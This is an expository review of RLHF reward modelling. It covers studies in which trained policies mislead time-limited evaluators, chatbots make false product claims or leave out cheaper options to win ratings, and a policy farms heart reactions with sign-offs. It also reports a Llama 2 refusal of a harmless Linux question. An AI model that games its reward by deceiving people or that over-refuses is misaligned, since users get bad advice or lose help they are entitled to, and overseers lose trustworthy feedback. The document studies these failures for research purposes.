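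### When approval and correctness come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when people judge answers they can't fully check. In one task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They compared the evaluators' judgements of answers with answers from people who had no time limit, and the judgements of programs with the results of full sets of unit tests.

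The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
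| Programming, two simple unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and wrote wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The programming reward was not a learned model, but its correlation with human judgements (0.59) was close to the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

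However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the question-answering experiments. The program cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average story length before passing it to the policy. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

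Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the reward model and the policy the full story, used a newer policy model that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the new policy model but cut the story as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues consider the missing information realistic because evaluators can't read a long article for every answer.

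The human results still show how misleading a policy can become when its reward contains almost no information about the truth. They are much weaker evidence about RLHF with a reward model that can check the answers. The critique also suggests an easier remedy than hindsight: giving the evaluator or the reward model information that already exists. Waiting for the outcome is worthwhile when that information doesn't exist yet or the evaluator can't get it.

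### Foresight value and hindsight value

Advice often has to be judged before its consequences are clear, because its value depends on what the user does with it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating of advice measures its foresight value, which is the utility a person expects given their beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility expected according to a separate model of the world, which the conversation cannot influence:

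- foresight value = expected utility, using the person's beliefs about the world
- hindsight value = expected utility, using the world model's beliefs

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable purchase counts as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If it truthfully says that none has it, the shopper buys nothing and the value is 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the false claim.

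A world model given the product data but not the conversation predicts that the television will lack 8K, so the false claim now has a value of −1, while the truthful answer still has a value of 0. The chatbot can still persuade the shopper to buy, but it no longer gains from making a false claim, because the claim can't change what the shopper finds on opening the box.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates the user's decision and its outcome, shows the outcome to an evaluator, and only then asks for feedback. This avoids exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate world model, because the chatbot's words don't affect the inaccuracies. But the chatbot can affect which product the user chooses. If the world model consistently overrates one brand, training could teach the chatbot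 to recommend that brand, even without making false claims about it.

### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping advice. The chatbot sees a table of three products with eight features each, while the shopper has one required feature and must ask about it. In some versions the shopper also has to ask about prices. The true utility of the shopper's decision is

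- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

If two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one has a utility of 1 and buying the other has a utility of 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. Its choices supplied 10,000 preference comparisons for training. With partial hindsight, it received limited information about the outcome before choosing, such as whether the purchased product had the required feature. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

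| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO with a reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO with a reward model | Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, both training methods left shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training with a reward model (PPO) made this worse, giving significantly lower utility than training without one (DPO). When the feedback included outcomes, the two methods reached the same utility. In this task, the kind of feedback mattered much more than whether training used a reward model, and more effective optimisation did more harm when the feedback was wrong.

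The hindsight chatbots had much lower satisfaction scores in simulation, so a company that tracks only immediate ratings would see them as a failure. Their utility of 0.18 is also well below the maximum of 1, though some shops had no suitable product.

Evaluators with partial hindsight can also miss what the chatbot left out. In one conversation, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the shopper wanted, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, which the shopper bought. It did have adjustable racks, so the outcome gave the shopper no reason to complain. By the formula, the utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but the shopper had no way of knowing it was below 1. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure case. Their alternative, oracle hindsight, gives the evaluator all the relevant information, which real customers rarely have.

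The effects of training extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Hindsight also improved utility in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

### Two ratings from 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Half used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

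| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that asked for feedback only at the end of the chat could not have told them apart. People who gave the hindsight chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings were thus a useful guide to purchase quality only for the chatbot that wasn't trained to maximise them.

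These differences are large, but the participants responded to answers that the researchers had generated in advance for only ten shopping scenarios. The significance tests treat the participants as independent, so they overstate the evidence about other scenarios. The participants were also shopping to meet assigned requirements, not making purchases of their own.

Both chatbots in this study learned through DPO, not a reward model and PPO. The evidence that hindsight improves training with a reward model therefore comes entirely from simulation, where the same language model gave the feedback and played the shopper. The simulated outcomes were simple, since the product either had the feature or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that many real decisions have consequences that develop over several stages and are harder to simulate.

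Thirty people compared two chatbots in each of ten scenarios as a check on the simulated evaluator. The language model agreed with the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But an evaluator that agreed with the majority in only 80% of scenarios would still agree in all ten about 11% of the time. The check also appears to have covered only preferences formed straight after the conversations, so it does not show that the language model reacts to disappointing outcomes as people do.

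### Learning from a user's later messages

Chatbot users often reveal what was wrong with an answer in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) turns such messages into preference comparisons. If a user replies "Could you provide more details?", a language model rewrites the answer with more detail, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. Follow-ups of this kind make up about 27% of user messages in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Following some of them would make the answer worse, so the method discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original on a separate measure of the user's preferences. It then trains the policy with a direct preference method.

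*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads what follows an agent's response, either the user's reply or the output of a tool such as a search program, and decides whether it contains information that could have improved the response. If so, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. Under its instructions, the judge must not treat a tool's output as information the agent should already have had, since that output exists only because the agent used the tool.

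The benefits of this feedback are less clear. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, but training on it improved results on one chat benchmark, MTBench, and not on a harder one. Having a strong language model use the feedback to revise a weaker model's answer was not necessarily better than having the strong model answer from scratch. So when such training works, some of the gain may come from the model that writes the revisions rather than from the user. The study also assumed that feedback was always about the most recent answer. Users sometimes want to change an earlier one, so identifying which answer the feedback is about is another credit assignment problem.

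Later messages also reveal only the problems that users notice during the conversation. A shopper who wrongly believes a television has 8K resolution may thank the chatbot and leave. To learn about the mistake, the company would have to link the conversation to a later event, such as a return.

### Delay, noise and luck

Evaluators have more information if they wait longer before giving feedback, and Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains. Suppose an evaluator sees the consequences for N steps after the interaction, rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, and the reward at each step spans a range of 1. Ignoring all later consequences can then change the difference between two policies' expected utilities by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. If each step is a day, the evaluator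 would need to wait about seven weeks for the error to become negligible. By then, developers may have replaced the policy, and the feedback would describe behaviour that the new policy no longer produces.

Simulation avoids the wait, but a simulator can go out of date as well. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model predicted how well a policy's proposals would work, and the researchers carried out some of the proposals to check. When they kept the predictor fixed, the share of rewarded proposals that were actually below average rose from 18% at step 16 of training to 46% at step 64 and 55% at step 128. When they updated the predictor during training, the share stayed between 30% and 36%. The study didn't use human feedback, but a simulated shopper could become unreliable in the same way once a chatbot starts giving unfamiliar advice.

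Real behaviour is also a noisy sign of what people value. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) used clicks on suggested questions as preference labels and found that users clicked the first suggestion more often because of its position. Its reward model predicts a range of likely values instead of a single score, and training favours suggestions that score well with little uncertainty. This helps with random variation, but a model can still predict wrong values with little uncertainty if position has biased all its data in the same direction.

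Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose one piece of advice works for 70% of users and another for 60%. If one user tries each, 18% of the time the worse advice succeeds and the better advice fails, and 54% of the time both have the same result. A reward model can average out this luck if it has enough cases. A simulator can run the same advice a hundred times, whereas a real user experiences only one outcome. However, the simulated average is only as accurate as the simulator's probabilities.

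Rare harms are harder to learn from experience. If some advice causes a serious loss for 1 user in 100, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 50 users suffers it. All 50 could then honestly report that the advice worked. An expert who knew the risk could have rejected the advice before anyone tried it.

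## Whether a reward model's test score predicts the trained policy

Training and grading a policy for every candidate reward model would be slow and expensive, so developers test the reward models and train a policy only with the most promising one. This works if reward models with higher test scores also produce better policies. Several research groups have checked whether they do, and the results depend on how developers use the reward model.

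### Ways to grade a reward model

The simplest test uses comparisons that developers did not train the reward model on. If annotators preferred answer A to answer B, the reward model is correct when it gives A the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum at 60–75% and doubt that reward models will reach 100%. People often disagree about the same pair, so even an ideal model would get some pairs wrong.

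Benchmark suites apply the same test to standard sets of prompts. *RewardBench* (2024), for example, covers chat, reasoning and safety. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect subtle changes in content without favouring a particular style, and RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five, the reward model has to pick the only correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores red and green about equally, and both well above any wrong answer.

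In the paper's table, the leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. These standings date from 2025, though researchers still used the benchmark in 2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics*.

A best-of-N test is closer to how developers use a reward model. A policy generates N answers to a question with a known solution, and researchers check whether the answer the reward model scores highest is correct. If 8 of 32 answers are correct, a random choice would be correct 25% of the time, while a perfect reward model would always select a correct answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) plots the success rate for every N from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, many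 reward models did worse with 32 answers than with fewer, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra gave an early explanation of why a reward model with a good test score might not lead to a good policy. They call the problem objective mismatch, a term from research on agents that learn to predict their environment and then plan with those predictions. In that research, the most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best plans, because it may be accurate about details that don't affect the agent's decisions.

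In RLHF, a reward model that predicts people's choices well may not produce a policy that does well on other tests or with users. Developers often assume that the policy is improving as long as its reward is rising, but Lambert and Calandra say nobody has proved this. They mention a Llama 2 chatbot that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. A reward model that overvalues caution could encourage such refusals and still rank most ordinary pairs of responses correctly.

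Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise describes measuring accuracy on a fixed set of preferences as common practice, but questions whether anyone has validated that accuracy as a predictor of policy performance. To validate it, researchers have to train policies on different reward models while keeping everything else the same.

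### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues did this with nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with another of the 16. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and three unmodified language models.

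The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, averaged over five tests, and the Arena score of the policy trained on its choices.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correct answers | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
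| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced policies that performed about as well as the starting policy. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting policy, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 55% of votes between the two.

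Accuracy on a separate set of human votes predicted these scores best. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the policies' results. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories, such as mathematics or hard prompts. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training.

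With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine policies, so the best measure probably looks better than it would on new policies. Removing just one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation between the table's two columns from about 0.60 to about 0.33.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' results. However, the researchers had chosen nine reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the scores differed little, and the negative correlation doesn't show that the benchmark is useless. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues had not tuned their own reward models to either the old or the new benchmark, and they found that scores on the two agreed more for these models than for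 other developers' models.

### Best-of-N compared with reinforcement learning

DPO is not reinforcement learning, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. Malik and colleagues tested both best-of-N selection and PPO.

For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The average score of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. Some of this correlation is expected, because reward models also pick the best of several answers on that benchmark.

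One study used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models it had scored on a benchmark. The policy's average score was 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The benchmark roughly identified the reward models that led to poor policies. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, about as good as the DPO version. The best PPO policy did slightly better than the DPO version.

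This pattern held only when the reward model suited the policy. Results were much worse when developers had built the reward model from a different starting model than the policy's, such as Llama Instruct, or trained it on prompts unlike those used for PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well but PPO results badly.

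Coverage theory explains why unfamiliar prompts cause problems. The effect of the starting model is harder to explain, because the starting model doesn't change which comparisons the reward model learns from. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model and data, rather than downloading the finished reward model.

### The accuracy paradox

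In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained reward models on the factual questions and marked errors collected by Wu and colleagues, and saved copies at many points during training. The copies' accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factual errors and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO. In nearly every case they present, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

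One possible reason is reward variance, as Razin and colleagues' report on compressed scores suggests. But the result could also be due to chance. If 20 reward models are equally good for training and the policies' grades vary somewhat at random, the most accurate reward model has only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the top policy. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues would need to train several policies on each reward model and compare the average grades.

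The grades are also uncertain because they came from three other reward models, not from people. Those models had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely higher than those of the best reward models in the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold for other data or larger language models.

### Specialised tests from 2026

More recent benchmarks also give mixed results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's preferences. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. The correlation was no lower for PPO than for best-of-N, but the evidence is weak. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were ranked. With only six, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise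 by chance.

*PRMB* (2026) compared a benchmark for counselling conversations with RewardBench 2. The counselling benchmark had a correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results, and RewardBench 2 had 0.633. The paper treats the counselling benchmark as more reliable because only its correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.036 against p = 0.067). These p-values imply about nine reward models, which is too few to show which benchmark predicts better. The test also graded answers by their similarity to a counsellor's response, though a good answer could use quite different words.

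A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. If it prefers a correct answer only because the answer is long, its choice counts as accurate, but it trains the policy to write long answers. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The accuracy of their choices only weakly predicted policy quality after RLHF. A score that also accounted for the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one set of comparisons.

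Shang and colleagues tried to improve on ordinary accuracy by ignoring harmless errors, but even their measures correlated only weakly with the gain in true reward. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to judge a reward model without training a policy on it.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold model

A reward model's test score is a single number, but the quality of the policy changes throughout training. To find out when the policy stops improving, researchers need its true score at many points, which would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true ones.

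The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then used each smaller model either to pick the best of N answers or to train a policy with PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence has a simple formula:

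KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With 16 answers, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so d is about 1.35. The gold score, measured as the gain over the starting policy, closely followed these curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here, a sets how quickly the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as d increases. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The best-of-N curve is a·d − b·d², and its slope is a − 2b·d. The slope is zero at d = a/(2b), where the score peaks at a²/(4b).

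If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, and its height is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The KL divergence there is 2.5² = 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

| Number of answers | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With 16 answers, the developer gets 79% of the largest possible gain, and trying thousands more adds little before the score begins to fall. If b were 0.4, the score would peak at only 0.625, when d = 1.25 (12 answers). A developer who used the same N with both reward models could therefore improve the answers with one and go past the peak with the other.

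For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve peaks at d = e, or about 2.72, with a height of b·d = 1.36. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

In one example of over-optimisation, the policy produced many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a reward model with 12 million parameters chose the one it scored highest. From 10 answers it chose a sponge, which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored higher, at 0.90, but the gold model scored lower, at −0.34.

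The researchers worked out the best-of-N formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000. It still fitted well, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so developers could optimise further before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, the value of a stayed nearly constant. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak gold score from 1.36 at d = 2.72 to 1.79 at d = 4.48.

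More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on four times as many new comparisons improved it considerably.

Making the policy larger had less effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

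The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much like stopping training early, but it did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A developer therefore cannot apply a safe KL limit found for best-of-N to PPO. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

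### What later studies confirmed and revised

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score under PPO with different language models. Direct preference methods follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. This supports Xu and colleagues' argument that leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation.

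Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the expected reward a learner can gain from a given number of comparisons. They treat the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2M, whose expected reward is at most about σ·√(2 log 2M) above the average.

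This limit is 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 4.9σ with 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only 27%. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ·√(2K), so the smaller of the two limits applies. A developer should therefore let K grow roughly in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify a sample about ten times as large.

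They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels contained errors. The experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

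Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and a calculation that reweights existing answers to imitate training with a KL penalty. They did not train a policy, so their rule for choosing K is still untested for PPO.

### Ensembles

A developer can reduce over-optimisation by fitting several reward models to the same comparisons and trusting a high score only if their scores are similar. Suppose three reward models score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2. The average is 0.5, which might still reinforce such answers. A worst-case rule uses the lowest score, −0.2. An uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average.

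*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared these rules using a gold model. In best-of-N, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation, but simple averaging did when 25% of the labels were wrong. In PPO, the first two rules matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of the KL penalty. They reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty. The penalty therefore seems more useful with an ensemble than it did alone in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

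Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* used one reward model with three scoring layers and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single reward models. But policies still exploited flaws that every member shared, and no rule for combining scores can detect an error on which all the reward models agree.

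### Refreshed labels

New comparisons of the trained policy's answers can correct such errors, if the annotators recognise them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same, each round adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

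The gain from refreshing the labels over k rounds is b·d·log k. In the earlier example, with b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, three rounds would add about 1.49 to the original score of 1.36. Going from three rounds to six would add another 0.94.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models became more accurate, but the improvements began to level off after about three rounds. The original prediction's assumption that every round would work equally well evidently does not hold for long.

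The simulation also compared starting points for each round. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from the previous round's policy keeps its progress but may also keep bad behavior learned from an earlier reward model.

Abramson and colleagues' tower-building agents, trained with feedback from real people, also improved after a second round of feedback, but the study did not separate the effect of newer labels from the effect of having more labels.

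### Why a gold model is not a person

The labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model, like those from the synthetic teachers in the control experiments, contained no accidental errors. Researchers can imitate such errors by changing labels at random, as Aouad and colleagues did with about a third of theirs. But human mistakes are often systematic, and collecting more labels does not average out a mistake that most annotators make.

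Gold-model experiments also leave out the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model could predict the annotators' approval perfectly and still train the wrong behaviour. The policies Wen and colleagues trained misled time-limited evaluators in a similar way.

The gold model also makes errors. In the riddle example, it scored an answer about a pothole at 0.55, above the sponge at 0.48, although most people would consider the sponge the right answer. If a smaller reward model makes the same error, training on it will raise the gold score without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to people.

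Human votes avoid this problem, but the only large set of them in the correlation studies covers policies trained with DPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO but graded them on benchmark tests. Chen and colleagues also used PPO but graded the policies with other reward models. A direct test would be to train policies with reinforcement learning on many reward models, several times each, and have people compare the policies at different points in training.

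## Reward models trained on users' reactions in deployed products

In an A/B test, a company that runs a chatbot randomly gives some users a new policy and others the current one, then compares how the two groups behave. Developers can also fit reward models to users' thumbs-up ratings and emoji reactions instead of paying annotators.

### Predicting a heart

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on users' heart reactions to messages from Meta's AI chatbot. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because they are linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like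 the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so the link doesn't show that a policy that earns more hearts will keep more users.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on 1 million messages, of which 100,000 (10%) had hearts. Normally only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages, which only a popular product can supply.

Each label belongs to a single message, so there are no pairs to put into the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers trained the model to predict the probability of a heart, with the same kind of loss that Nayak and colleagues used for reason tags. A missing heart is weak evidence about quality, because most good answers don't get one either. To check that a model can learn to rank answers from separate labels, Han and colleagues split up the pairs in a public set of comparisons. The model trained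 on the separated answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs.

On later conversations, the reward model trained on heart reactions ranked a message that received a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected training with it to improve only tone and style.

They also checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. The model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when that version went live. Even with only ten versions, the true correlation is probably above 0.8. Most benchmarks correlate less strongly with policy quality, but the heart model's task was easier because it predicted the same behaviour it had learned from. The correlation could also weaken once a policy trains on the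 score, as happened with other reward models in the over-optimisation experiments.

### Three weights in a live test

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy, giving the heart model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions used a helpfulness model weighted 0.7 and a safety model weighted 0.3, both fitted to annotators' judgements. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a KL penalty. Each version answered at least 1 million prompts from randomly assigned users.

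| Weight of heart model | Predicted heart score | Live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The heart model had predicted gains of 18% and 33%, both too high but within the margin of error. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

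At the highest weight, the policy also overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation. When a user typed gibberish, the policy sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. But the sign-offs account for little of the total gain. If messages with "bye" still received hearts at twice the average rate, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

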